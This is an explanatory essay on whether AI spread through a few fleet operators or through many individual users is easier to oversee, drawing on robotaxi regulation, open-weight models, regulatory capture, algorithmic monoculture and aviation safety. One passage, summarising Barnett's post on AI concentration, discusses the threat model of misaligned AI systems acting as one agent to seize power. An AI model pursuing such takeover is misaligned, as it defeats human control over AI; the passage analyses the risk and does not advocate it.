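# How the spread of AI through fleets or individual users affects oversight

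## What it means for AI to spread through fleets or through individuals

An AI system can spread in two broad ways. A few organisations can run many copies of it and sell the service those copies provide, as robotaxi companies do with driverless cars. Or many people can each get the system for themselves, as they did with private cars and personal computers and now do with chatbots. The difference affects oversight because anyone who wants to monitor a system, stop it when it goes wrong or hold it to safety rules may have to deal with one company or with several million households.

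Take a robotaxi first. On November 5, 2026, three driverless cars run by Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, drove into a construction zone on a California freeway. The next day another one tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. According to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026), the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from California freeways on November 11. That same day Waymo stopped selling freeway rides everywhere it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the California ban had no force. Nobody had to trace the cars or write to their owners. (Noticing the problem took longer than stopping it: the department said that similar incidents had occurred on May 18.)

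Suppose someone downloads an open-weight AI model to a home computer. "Open-weight" means that anyone can download, keep and run the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. If the developer discovers a dangerous flaw a month later, it can publish a corrected version, and the websites that distribute the old one can take it down, which will stop many casual users from getting it. But *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that nobody can roll back the copies already downloaded, and that the developer cannot guarantee that anyone will adopt the fix. The copy at home keeps working as before, and the developer does not know that it exists.

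### Two paths and four roles

In the fleet path, a few operators each run many copies of a system before individuals own or control any. In the individual path, many people each own or direct a copy or account from the start.

Many older technologies reached institutions long before households. Truslow and Higgins of the Eno Center for Transportation, a research organisation, give the example of satellite navigation. In the 1960s it was so expensive to install that only governments and industrial users adopted it, and ordinary people got it after receivers became small and cheap in the late 1990s. In *Power to the people* (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy treats this order as usual and argues that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have reversed it by helping ordinary people more than companies or governments.

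As a description of who benefited, that was plausible. But the people who took up ChatGPT did not take possession of anything. The model stayed on a company's computers, and the company could change it overnight for all of them. So "did it go to firms or to people?" is too blunt a question, and it helps to separate four roles:

- The developer builds the system.
- The provider hosts or updates it for others and can change it centrally.
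- The operator runs it day to day and decides where it works.
- The user is the person it serves, such as the rider in the back seat.

One party often fills several of these roles. Waymo is developer, provider and operator, and a motorist who switches on lane-keeping is both operator and user. The table shows how many parties typically fill each role. A hosted chatbot runs on its provider's computers, and people use it over a network. An AI lab's own agents are systems that carry out long tasks for the company that built them.

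| | Developer | Provider | Operator | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi | few | few | few | many riders |
| Private car with driver assistance | few | few, if the maker can update it remotely | many owners | many drivers |
| Hosted chatbot | few | few | many account holders | many |
| Open-weight model | few, plus many who modify it | many, or none | many | many |
| An AI lab's own agents | one | one | one | the lab's staff |

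The developer column hardly changes from row to row because few companies build leading systems, however those systems then spread. A flaw introduced in development can therefore reach large numbers of people in any row. The chatbot and the open-weight model look alike to the user but differ in whether a provider runs them. The robotaxi and the private car differ in who operates them.

Truslow and Higgins, whose work Lyft funded, note that nobody can yet buy a fully self-driving car for personal use. They expect such a car to need a subscription for remote assistance and digital maps, so its owner would decide where it goes but still depend on a company to keep it running.

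The last row shows that concentrated deployment is not necessarily visible. It is the most concentrated case, with one company filling every role, but the authorities may not know that the system is running. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes AI developers using AI internally to automate major parts of their safety and oversight work. The research it calls for includes infrastructure to make outside authorities aware of internal deployments that cross regulatory thresholds.

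(A caution about words. The definitions in the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission's *Article 3* page sets out, cut things differently. There "operator" covers nearly everyone in the supply chain, and "provider" means roughly the party that develops a system and puts its name on it. The closest match to an operator in the sense used above is the Act's "deployer", but that term leaves out people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. The person with the downloaded model may therefore be an operator in the ordinary sense and not a deployer in the legal one.)

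### Three things that can be concentrated

Matthew Barnett's *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"* (2024) draws similar distinctions for a different purpose. It responds to Richard Ngo, who had proposed sorting AI "takeoffs", or periods of very rapid AI progress, by whether they happen inside one organisation or across many organisations and countries. Barnett objected that people who talk about concentrated AI seldom specify what they think is concentrated. They may mean development, if a few actors build most of the leading models. They may mean service, if a few companies host the models and sell access. Concentrated development does not necessarily lead to concentrated service, because a developer can license its model to any number of hosts. Or they may mean control, which for Barnett is the power to direct AI systems and choose their tasks. A single government could control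 every major system, or billions of users could each direct their own.

His reading in 2024 was that development was becoming concentrated and service probably was too, while control remained with a large number of users.

Barnett gives two reasons for caring about this. First, people otherwise talk past each other. Someone who counts leading labs and someone who counts users can reach opposite conclusions about whether AI is concentrated, and both be right. Second, it bears on the risk from misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human ones. A common fear is that all powerful AI systems will come to act as one agent with one goal and seize power. Barnett points out that this fear depends on control being concentrated. If a few firms build and host the models but millions of people use them for different purposes, he thinks a single dominant agent becomes much less likely.

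One commenter on the post doubted that the three can be separated, arguing that if a few companies hold the models and the hardware, they can cut everybody else off, and in a takeoff they probably will. Barnett answered that Amazon has the final say over a server it rents out, but it depends on its customers' money, so in practice the customers decide what runs on the server. He added that contracts and law could strengthen the customers' position, as they do for people with bank accounts. He conceded that control might prove less dispersed than it looked, for example if a government could have nationalised the AI companies all along.

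Barnett and the commenter each describe something that matters for oversight. Barnett describes who directs the AI day to day, and the commenter describes who can shut it off, which is mostly what a regulator dealing with a dangerous system cares about. Users direct a hosted chatbot, but the provider can still disconnect them. That control is a problem for anyone who fears the provider, though it helps when a faulty model must be withdrawn quickly.

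Barnett's reassurance is also limited. Scattered control makes it harder for all systems to pursue one goal, but they can still all fail because of the same bug. If a million people are using a hosted model for a million different tasks and an update breaks the model, it breaks for all of them.

### Monitoring, recall and standards

Oversight comes down to three tasks, and a path that makes one of them easy may make another hard.

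Monitoring means seeing what a system does in use and what harm results. Smith and Wansley (2026), in *Regulating Robotaxis*, explain that a robotaxi's automated driving system can record what its sensors detected and which commands its software sent. But it produces far too much data to keep in raw form, and where no law requires otherwise, the company decides, perhaps strategically, what to collect, transmit and retain. An agency that monitors a fleet therefore relies largely on data the operator chose to keep.

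The provider of a hosted model can also watch for abuse, though it sees little of what people finally do with the model, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer cannot see even that much and can only guess at misuse from indirect signs, such as abuse reported by providers of comparable hosted models.

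However, outsiders can examine the inside of an open-weight model. Tse and colleagues list this as a benefit, because independent researchers can audit the model for bugs and biases, check the developer's claims against its actual behaviour, and attack it with the same tools that real adversaries would use. Spreading AI to individuals through open-weight models can therefore make a system easier to examine but its use nearly impossible to follow, and using the word "transparency" for both obscures this tradeoff.

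A recall is a formal action to repair, restrict or withdraw a product found to be unsafe. Where the provider can reach every copy, the repair may be an over-the-air update, a software change that doesn't require a visit to a workshop. The decision can still be hard. Smith and Wansley list three options for a developer that finds a danger in its driving software. It can update the software at once and risk introducing a new fault. It can suspend its cars, limit them or run them in a degraded mode, which deprives people of transport they need. Or it can do nothing and risk the harm. Suspension presumably disrupts more people as a city comes to depend on the fleet. When Waymo stopped offering freeway rides in November 2026, its customers could still take the same cars on city streets, so the episode is a fairly undemanding test of how readily an operator will suspend service.

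American authorities already hold companies that develop automated driving to stricter standards than ordinary motorists, including wider incident reporting and, in some states, higher minimum insurance. Smith and Wansley attribute this partly to the fact that such vehicles have so far come only in fleets. A company can handle complicated rules that a private owner could not. Rules for a few companies also meet less, or at least different, political resistance than rules for tens of millions of car owners. Smith and Wansley doubt that this will last. They point out that Uber established itself in cities before those cities could enforce their old rules or write new ones.

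### When one fault reaches many copies

A shared failure is one fault or event that disables or misleads many copies of a system at the same time. Fleets are prone to shared failures because every robotaxi in a company's fleet carries a copy of the same driving system. Smith and Wansley say that, in a sense, the cars all have the same driver. During a storm in November 2026, several Waymo cars in San Francisco could not cope with flooded streets and caused traffic jams. Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on flooded streets* that the company then temporarily paused its service in the city. Human drivers misjudge floods too, but they do so in different ways. However, a company can pause its whole fleet in a city, which no one can do with human drivers.

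Systems run by separate individuals can also fail together, though, because what the copies have in common matters more than how many people run them. Tse and colleagues warn that when a few open-weight models underlie a large share of applications, unresolved flaws spread to all of them and can produce correlated, cascading failures. If ten thousand independent operators run the same open-weight model, they all have its flaws, and no provider can fix every copy at once. This situation, in which many decision makers rely on the same or very similar systems, is called monoculture. Conversely, a city with three robotaxi companies and three separately developed driving systems has few operators but a fair amount of variety. Smith and Wansley favour competition among robotaxi companies partly because independent systems might eventually serve as backups for one another.

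### Two hypotheses

One view is that a few fleet operators are easier to watch and correct than many individual users. The regulator knows who the operators are, and they have permits to lose and staff to handle complicated rules. They can also see across their whole fleet, so a fault found in one car can lead to a repair in every car. If something goes badly wrong, the regulator can stop it the same day with one order to one company. By contrast, many individual users will never hear about a problem with their copy of the AI, and some who do will ignore it.

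The rival view is that when a few operators run the systems, one fault can cause a widespread failure, and those operators control what outsiders learn about it. Everyone depends on the same few systems, so a bad update or an unforeseen storm affects everyone at once. The company that caused the harm also holds the records of it. Ordering a company's vehicles off the road becomes harder as the company grows, because people need the service and the regulator may come to rely on the company for expertise and information.

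Smith and Wansley welcome fleets as easier to regulate, but they fear that a few corporations will control much of the transport system. These views are compatible, because fleets could have fewer lingering faults but more widespread ones. Whether fleets are better overall would then depend on how much worse the widespread faults are, and on whether they are corrected before they do damage.

Smith and Wansley point out that much of the case for robotaxis is a case for automated driving over human driving, and that privately owned automated cars could have many of the same advantages. Likewise, a well-supervised robotaxi company is evidence in favour of fleets only if the same technology would be harder to supervise in private hands.

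The evidence on this question is uneven. Theory can show how having fewer operators would help or hurt oversight, but not by how much. Historical cases cover whole technologies over decades, but those technologies differed in many ways besides who ran them. Recall records count repaired and unrepaired cars, though a car that needs a workshop visit is a poor stand-in for software that a company can change overnight. Self-driving cars come closest to a direct test, although private owners can so far buy only driver assistance.

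Case reports of large failures show how far one fault can spread and how long people take to stop it. They can't show how often this happens, because investigators write them only about large failures. Experiments that put the same questions to different AI models measure whether the models fail on the same questions, and therefore whether using several models would offer any protection. Usage and release records show who has general-purpose AI and who could withdraw it, but not who would. Legal texts establish who owes which duty, though they don't show whether anyone enforces it.

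## Theory: why fewer operators could make oversight easier or failures larger

The political half of Smith and Wansley's case for fleets is that rules for a few companies meet less resistance than rules for millions of car owners. Car insurance is an example. In 1963 South Carolina required motorists to carry $10,000 of liability cover, or about $230,000 today after adjusting for medical inflation. The state now requires $25,000 for one person's injury, and many other states have similar minimums. But California requires a company to prove that it can pay a $5 million judgment before it may test automated cars. San Francisco's voters also approved a tax of up to 3.25% on ride-hailing fares in 2019, which people who drive their own cars through the same traffic don't pay. Because 92% of American households own a motor vehicle, almost all voters would bear a new burden on car owners themselves,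 whereas one on fleets appears to fall on somebody else.

This advantage may not last. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described the problem now known as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, governments can still change its course, but they don't know enough about its harms to choose well. By the time they do, changing course is hard. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that early technologies are still changing, and that their effects become evident only as people build them into products and come to depend on them. By then, economic and political interests are also committed to the technology's expansion.

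Smith and Wansley therefore want governments to act while automated cars still come only in fleets. A rule that applies to the first fleets could set a minimum standard for companies and individuals who enter the market later. Their clearest example is a requirement that all robotaxis be electric. It would probably meet little opposition, but the large American robotaxi companies already use electric cars, so it would cost them almost nothing. A rule that the companies strongly opposed would better test whether fleets are politically easier to regulate.

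Smith and Wansley also warn that regulating whatever is easiest to regulate can backfire. Rules that burden robotaxis and spare privately owned automated cars will push people towards the private cars. If private cars are harder to oversee, such rules will shrink the part of the market that regulators can oversee more easily. Smith and Wansley would prefer to charge every form of travel for the harm it causes, and would settle for rules on robotaxis alone only if nothing broader is possible.

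Smith and Wansley's larger worry is that one company will dominate. Driving software costs billions to develop but comparatively little to copy to another city, and a company with more riders drives fewer empty miles between them. Today, if a taxi app charges too much, customers can drive their own cars instead. If they sell those cars, they lose that option, and a company could infer from someone's ride history that she has no alternative and charge her more. They would let any safe company enter the market, ban fares based on a rider's past choices, and keep the power to set prices in reserve.

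### Could a few operators capture their regulator?

Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees instead of the public. The idea is usually traced to the economist George Stigler, although he never used the phrase in the article that made it famous, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. Stigler (1971) treated regulation there as something industries want and often get, because the state can give them money and keep out competitors. He also tried to explain why relatively small groups succeed in getting it.

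For that he drew on Mancur Olson's 1965 book on collective action. ProMarket (2021), a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, summarises the argument that lobbying takes joint effort, which a compact group of producers organises better than a scattered public. Suppose a safety rule would cost an industry $100 million a year. A single operator would save the whole sum by defeating the rule, so it could justify a very large lobbying budget. Each of ten equal operators would save $10 million, and each would prefer the other nine to pay for the lobbyists. If the same cost fell on a million car owners, each would have $100 at stake, and hardly anyone would even write a letter opposing the rule.

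Olson's reasoning seems to contradict Smith and Wansley. It implies that a million car owners would be the weakest lobby of all, while Smith and Wansley treat car owners as the group that governments are afraid to anger. The likely explanation is that owners don't have to organise, because they notice a new charge on their own car and politicians know that they will. Companies, unlike owners, notice how an agency defines a reportable crash or how long they must keep their logs. So having few operators probably makes it easier to impose a visible burden but harder to get the technical details right, and AI safety rules consist largely of technical details.

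A handful of AI operators would fit Stigler's theory in other ways. Each has a great deal at stake and knows more about its systems than any official does. Operators can also recruit their users. Smith and Wansley write that when legislators and regulators cracked down on Uber and Lyft, the companies encouraged customers to lobby state representatives, who in many states legalised the service and overrode the cities. An operator can therefore add its users' votes to the organising advantage of a small group. A company with a popular chatbot could likewise ask its users to lobby for a product they use every day.

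There are also reasons to doubt the theory. Another essay in ProMarket, generally admiring, lists five core weaknesses in Stigler's article, with overclaiming first. Regulators sometimes act against the companies they know best. Smith and Wansley recount how California made Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, halve its fleet in 2023 after a crash with a fire engine, and suspended its permit later that year. Neither decision left a city without transport, so neither shows what a regulator would do if acting against a company meant cutting off a city's transport. AI companies also disagree about which rules they want. A company that sells access to a hosted model might welcome strict rules on open-weight models that a company giving away its weights would fight.

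A regulator that listens to industry can still produce good rules. Wansley (2015) defends what he calls "virtuous capture", in which reformers use interest groups' influence to obtain desirable regulation they could not get otherwise. For example, a manufacturer with an unusually good braking system would profit from a law that made every competitor fit one.

Costly rules can help large firms even when industry has not captured the regulator. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes how the economist Sam Peltzman softened Stigler's claim, accepting that some rules may do more good than harm but pointing out that large firms bear their cost more easily. Proving to the American drug regulator that a medicine is safe and effective is much harder for a small innovator than for an established company, and many smaller banks left the market after the financial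 reforms of 2010. Nevada intended its insurance requirement for automated cars to keep out individuals and small companies that might test their inventions irresponsibly. Smith and Wansley consider fleet companies' ability to handle complex rules an advantage. But complex rules also reduce the number of fleet companies, and those that remain are larger when they fail.

Ten years before the robotaxi article, Wansley (2016) argued in *Regulation of Emerging Risks* that consolidation helps an industry defeat regulators. Under American law, an agency that wants to make a rule must publish it, answer comments, estimate costs and benefits, and defend the result in court. With a new technology, the agency lacks the facts to do any of this, and firms can make matters worse by deliberately flooding it with comments. The agency therefore waits for better information, and by the time it can justify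 a rule, the industry has consolidated and gained the political power to block it. Wansley proposes letting agencies temporarily ban a risky technology while they run experiments on it.

He admits that he can't prove this in the abstract, and he relies mainly on two cases, fracking and e-cigarettes. Still, his account suggests that the number of operators matters less than their size and age. Four new companies with a few hundred cars each are easy to regulate but may become very hard to regulate once they carry half a city to work.

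### How long a fault stays hidden

Suppose a fleet operator and a group of private owners run the same model of automated car, and its software has a fault that appears once every million miles. Engineers need to see five cases before they recognise a pattern. The numbers are invented.

The fleet's 4,000 cars each drive 200 miles a day, so together they cover 800,000 miles and produce 0.8 faults a day. If the operator logs every fault, it has its five cases after about 6 days. The 4,000 private cars each drive 35 miles a day, or 140,000 miles together. If owners report only 5% of the faults, five reports take about 714 days to arrive. If the cars send telemetry (operating data sent automatically to the maker) that captures every fault, the wait falls to about 36 days.

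| | Miles a day | Share of faults reported | Days until five reports | Faults that have happened by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet, everything logged | 800,000 | 100% | 6 | 5 |
| Private cars, owners report | 140,000 | 5% | 714 | 100 |
| Private cars with telemetry | 140,000 | 100% | 36 | 5 |
| Fleet that passes on few cases | 800,000 | 5% | 125 | 100 |

The fleet is about 114 times faster than the private owners who report by hand. Logging accounts for a factor of 20 and heavier use for a factor of 5.7, and those two multiply to 114. Nothing is left over for ownership itself. (These are averages. With only five events, luck alone could easily halve the wait or nearly double it.)

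The number of days is also slightly misleading, since a fleet that drives more finds the fault sooner partly because the fault occurs sooner. The last column, which counts the faults that occur before five are reported, is closer to what a regulator cares about, and logging explains the whole difference there. Five faults occur if every one is logged, whoever owns the cars, compared with a hundred if only 5% are reported. Adding more private cars would shorten the wait but not reduce the number of faults. About 457,000 private cars would produce five reports as quickly as the fleet does, but still only after a hundred faults.

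Ownership probably matters through its effect on logging. A fleet operator has its own use for the data, since it must send someone to collect a stranded car. Private owners may object to a car that sends data about them, and a maker that has already been paid has less reason to monitor it. But these are differences in incentives, and a law requiring telemetry could remove much of the gap in logging.

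In the table's last row, the fleet operator has seen everything after 6 days, but the regulator waits 125 days if the operator passes on only one case in twenty. A regulator that hears only from the operator may therefore be worse off than one that receives telemetry directly from private cars. According to Smith and Wansley, California required companies to report miles and crashes during testing but not under a full deployment permit.

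The example also assumes that both groups of cars drive in the same conditions. In practice, most American robotaxis have operated within mapped zones in a few warm cities. Even with good logs, such a fleet won't find a fault that appears only on snow, whereas private owners who drive everywhere will find it.

### How much stops at once

Another example, also with invented numbers, is a city that depends entirely on automated cars. In one version, a single operator provides all the service and has a 1% chance each year of a failure that stops its fleet. In the other, ten operators each provide a tenth of the service, and each has an independent 1% chance of such a failure each year.

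The expected loss is the same in both cases, at 1% of the service a year. The single operator has a 1 in 100 chance each year of losing the whole service. Each of the ten has the same chance of losing a tenth of it, which is an expected loss of 0.1% per operator and 1% in total.

What differs is how the losses arrive. With ten operators, the chance that at least one fails in a given year is about 9.6%, so the city has some outage roughly once a decade instead of once a century. But large outages almost vanish. The chance that exactly five fail in the same year is the number of ways to choose five operators out of ten, multiplied by the chance that those five fail and the other five don't:

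252 × 0.01⁵ × 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.000000024

That probability is about 2 in 100 million, and the failures would still have to happen on the same day to cut the service by half. With a single operator, the chance that the whole service stops is 1 in 100.

This matters if losing all service once is worse than losing a tenth of it ten times, which is surely true for transport. When one of ten companies stops, its customers can try the other nine, as Smith and Wansley argue about a cyberattack that grounds one company's fleet. Those rivals may have few cars to spare, though, because Smith and Wansley also expect companies to save money by keeping fewer cars than peak demand would require. When the only company stops, nobody can get a ride. If harm grows with the square of the share lost, a total stoppage is a hundred times as bad as losing one of the ten companies, and the expected harm is about nine times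 higher with a single operator.

The single operator could make up for this by being more reliable. Under the same assumption, its yearly chance of failure would have to be about 0.11% instead of 1%, or nine times lower. That may be achievable, because a large company can afford more testing and a regulator can inspect one company more thoroughly than ten. The argument for fewer operators therefore depends on whether easier oversight lowers the chance of failure by more than concentration raises the damage. No theory shows that oversight would make failures nine times rarer, as this example requires.

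All of this assumes that the ten operators fail independently. But they might share a supplier, perhaps of driving software or of the computing service their cars rely on. If that supplier has a 1% chance of a failure that stops all its customers, there is a 1% chance that all ten operators stop together, the same as for the single operator. If each operator also has some risk of its own, the city is worse off than with one operator.

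Even a small shared risk makes a total stoppage much more likely. If ten operators each have a 1% risk of stopping, and a tenth of that risk comes from a supplier they share, the chance that all ten stop together is about 1 in 1,000. If their risks were independent, it would be 1 in 100 billion billion. A regulator who counts operators, or checks each one's safety record separately, will see ten companies with a 1% risk in both cases. To tell the cases apart, the regulator has to find out what the companies all depend on.

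The same reasoning applies to individual owners. If a million people's cars take the same software update, a fault in it could disable all of them on one morning, which would be practically impossible if the cars failed independently.

### When everyone takes the same advice

Operators that share a supplier may also make the same choices. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that this can do harm even when no system fails and the shared system is better than what it replaced.

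In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value, which is the same for both firms but which neither can see. A firm can have the candidates ranked by its own human evaluator, whose mistakes are independent of those of the other firm's evaluator, or by an algorithm that is more accurate but produces the same ranking for every firm that uses it. The firms hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate who is still available. They measure welfare as the total value of the two people hired.

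Suppose three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0. A human evaluator ranks the best one first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 59% of the time. These figures are invented, but the calculation uses the Mallows model, one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's ranking models. In this model, a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

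| | Other firm uses a human | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a human | 6.21 | 6.15 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.36 | 6.17 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whether the other firm uses it (6.17 versus 6.15) or not (6.36 versus 6.21). So both adopt it and each gets 6.17, but each would have got 6.21 if neither had adopted it.

The firm that hires second bears the loss. If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice, whereas with its own evaluator it would often get that evaluator's first choice. In the cases the theorem covers, when the two rankings are equally accurate but disagree about who is best, the evaluator's first choice is better on average than the algorithm's second choice.

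That is one of the theorem's two conditions. The other is that a firm hiring second does better when the firm ahead of it used a less accurate ranking, because a poor judge leaves better people behind. Write F for the value of the first hire and S for the value of the second, with H for human and A for algorithm, so that S(AH) is what the second firm gets with a human after the first used the algorithm. If the algorithm is only as accurate as a human, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm prefers a human. Make the algorithm gradually more accurate, and at some point that firm becomes indifferent:

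F(A) + S(AA) = F(H) + S(AH)

The left side is total welfare when both firms use the algorithm. Total welfare when both use humans is F(H) + S(HH), which is higher because the second condition makes S(HH) larger than S(AH). Making the algorithm very slightly more accurate will lead each firm to use it, but total welfare will still be lower than if both used humans.

The result depends on how the errors in the rankings are distributed. The conditions always hold in the Mallows model. They also hold with three candidates when errors follow a bell curve or the more sharply peaked Laplace distribution. But Kleinberg and Raghavan found a case with fifteen candidates and Laplace errors in which the second firm does better by sharing its rival's ranking. In another standard model, sharing makes no difference. The paradox also arises only when the algorithm is somewhat more accurate than the people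 it replaces, since a far more accurate one raises welfare even when everyone uses it.

The losses they computed are mostly small. The loss was about 4% in one three-candidate case, and with three firms the average hire's value fell only from 0.552 to 0.551 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they allowed a bad hire to cost a firm more than he or she produces, however, they could construct cases where sharing turned a positive total into a negative one.

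*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) has since put a limit on the damage. (This is Robert Kleinberg; the earlier paper is by Jon.) It proves that when each firm chooses its source selfishly, total welfare is at least half of the best possible, for any number of firms and any number of shared or private sources. The proof compares this outcome with the ideal one. Some of the people a firm would hire in the ideal case have already gone to firms ahead of it, so their value is already in the total. The rest are still available, and the firm could do at least as well as hiring them by switching sources. Since it has chosen not to switch, it must on average be doing as well already. One of these two groups accounts for at least half of the ideal value.

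They find this reassuring, and it is better than unlimited losses, but a guarantee of half still leaves room for a lot of harm. The guarantee also assumes that no candidate has negative value and that every source is at least as likely to put two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one. It weakens as sources break the second assumption, and disappears if there is no limit on how badly they break it. An algorithm that consistently underrates one kind of applicant would break it, and that is the sort of shared flaw people worry about most. If every employer uses such an algorithm, those applicants may find no job anywhere.

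The model doesn't apply to everything that operators might share. Its losses arise because the firms compete for the same few people. Two robotaxis don't compete for the correct way to turn left, so identical software costs them nothing of this kind. The model fits AI systems that choose among scarce things, such as job applicants or investments. There, it undermines the hope that many independent users will produce variety. Its firms are independent and free to choose, and each one sensibly chooses the same algorithm. (How often today's AI models actually make the same mistakes is a matter for experiment.)

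Kleinberg and Raghavan add that such losses could be hard to notice because they can persist at a low level without any dramatic failure. A regulator who audited the firms one at a time would find that each had switched to a more accurate ranking. Even someone with complete logs from every firm would find the loss only by combining them and checking whom all the firms had passed over.

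## History: airlines and private pilots, nuclear plants, cars and personal computers

Earlier technologies give some idea of how large these effects are. Flying is the most useful example because airlines and private pilots share the American skies under the same federal regulator. Nuclear plants have only ever had a few operators, cars went to private owners almost from the start, and computers moved from institutions to individuals.

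### Airlines and private pilots

Major American airlines had no fatal accidents on scheduled flights in 2024, according to the National Safety Council's *Airplane Crashes*. General aviation, which is nearly all civil flying apart from airlines and charter flights, had 0.721 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours, and 300 people died on board.

The figure did not stay at zero. In January 2025, PSA Airlines flight 5342 collided with an army helicopter near Washington, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* lists it among the two worst airline accidents worldwide that year. Such accidents are now so rare that one year's rate means little. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights worldwide from 2021 to 2025, compared with one per 3.5 million from 2012 to 2016.

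General aviation is getting safer too. The American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration or FAA (2026), put its fatal accident rate at 0.61 per 100,000 hours for the 2025 fiscal year. GAJSC (2026), a joint committee of government and the private-flying industry, estimated 0.52 for fiscal 2026 up to August 24. (These estimates cover a slightly different set of flights from the National Safety Council's. The FAA's figure for fiscal 2024 was 0.68.)

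The FAA can see far more of what airlines do than of what private pilots do. An airliner records hundreds of measurements throughout each flight, and since 2007 American airlines have pooled such data, with names removed, in a national programme. When planes from several airlines keep getting ground-proximity warnings on the same approach, analysts can spot the pattern even if each airline has had only one or two. Airlines take part voluntarily and control what they share, but they have chosen to share a lot, and the FAA has largely agreed not to punish them for what the data reveal.

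The FAA doesn't know how many hours private pilots fly. It estimates them from a survey with serious weaknesses, according to *General Aviation Safety* (2012), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. This makes simple questions hard to answer. GAO found that about 44% of the pilots in fatal accidents had flown the model they crashed for fewer than 100 hours. It couldn't tell whether inexperience made fatal accidents more likely, because nobody knew how many of the pilots who hadn't crashed were equally inexperienced. GAO recommended that the FAA require owners to report hours flown, which the FAA had discussed collecting at the annual inspection.

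Private planes are much harder to monitor than airliners but, at least on paper, not much harder to recall. When the FAA finds a dangerous fault in a type of aircraft, it can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order that tells owners what to inspect, repair or replace, and by when. It is illegal to fly a plane that doesn't comply, whether it is a privately owned Cessna or an airliner. A mechanic checks for outstanding directives at the annual inspection.

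Home-built planes are harder to fix this way. The builder may have designed the plane or fitted an engine never meant for aircraft, so no manufacturer can design a repair for the whole type. GAO found that amateur-built planes accounted for 21% of fatal general aviation accidents from 1999 to 2010 but only 4% of flight hours. They are the closest thing in aviation to an open-weight model that its user has modified. The comparison is loose because builders also test-fly unfamiliar planes themselves, which is dangerous however good the oversight is.

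### The Boeing 737 MAX

In 2018 and 2019, regulators used the same system of directives to address a fault in a new airliner, the Boeing 737 MAX. The plane had software that could push the nose down by itself based on a single sensor, and Boeing had not described this software in the pilots' manuals. On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor reading triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and 189 people died in the crash.

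Nine days later, the FAA issued an emergency directive. It required airlines to add instructions to their flight manuals but let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. That December, FAA analysts estimated that the uncorrected design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. On March 10, 2019, a second plane, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed and killed 157 people. China grounded the model the next day. The FAA grounded it on March 13, after most other regulators had.

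By then the world's 387 MAX aircraft, flown by 59 airlines, were out of service. As a recall, that is about as fast and complete as anyone could hope for: three days from the second crash, with no owners to trace and nobody ignoring a letter. Counted from the first crash, it took 135 days. The regulators could have reached the same 59 airlines just as easily in November, but the FAA was not yet willing to stop them. (It had also left much of the work of approving the design to Boeing's own employees, so it understood the software poorly to begin with.)

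The MAX was also a shared failure. Being separate companies with their own crews and maintenance didn't protect the airlines, because they had all bought planes with the same fault from one manufacturer. Most airlines also flew other models, which limited the disruption. Southwest, the largest American operator of the MAX, had 34 of them in a fleet of about 750 planes. An airline that flew only the MAX would have had to shut down until the planes returned to service, which took 20 months in the United States.

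### How much of the safety gap comes from fleets

The difference between zero and 0.721 doesn't by itself show that fleets are safer, because airlines also have professional crews, better aircraft and easier missions. General aviation includes several kinds of flying that differ in these respects, so comparing them helps to separate the causes. The table uses GAO's figures for 1999 to 2010. The last column divides each kind's share of fatal accidents by its share of hours, so a kind of flying with average risk would get 1.

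| Kind of flying | Typical flight | Fatal accidents | Flight hours | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | A pilot takes the family sightseeing | 77% | 40% | 1.9 |
| Instructional | A student flies with an instructor | 7% | 18% | 0.39 |
| Business | A pilot flies herself to a meeting | 5% | 14% | 0.36 |
| Corporate | A professional flies a company's employees | 1% | 14% | 0.07 |

People flying themselves on business trips had about a fifth of the risk per hour of people flying for personal reasons. Both groups are individuals flying private planes, so fleets can't explain the difference. The business travellers may have better planes, more practice or less temptation to take passengers sightseeing.

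Corporate flying was about five times safer again, or roughly 27 times safer than personal flying. More recent figures suggest a wider gap. Pilot Institute's *Is Flying Safer Than Driving?* (2024), a flight school's summary of federal data for 2012 to 2021, gives 21.1 fatal accidents per million hours for personal flying and 0.48 for corporate flying, a ratio of 44.

GAO attributes corporate flying's lower hourly accident rate to the pilots' training and experience and the safety equipment on their aircraft. It also notes that a corporate flight usually has one take-off and one landing and spends most of its time cruising, when few fatal accidents happen. A pilot flying for fun may take off and land several times in an hour. Part of the gap therefore comes from measuring risk per hour flown.

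GAO describes corporate aviation's safety record as similar to the airlines'. NBAA, the trade association for business aviation, reports that corporate flying had a lower accident rate than scheduled airlines in 2010 (0.07 versus 0.16 per 100,000 hours), but corporate accidents are too few for one year's ranking to mean much. Many companies that fly corporate aircraft own only one or two. An operator apparently doesn't need a large fleet to be about as safe as an airline, provided it employs professionals and equips them well.

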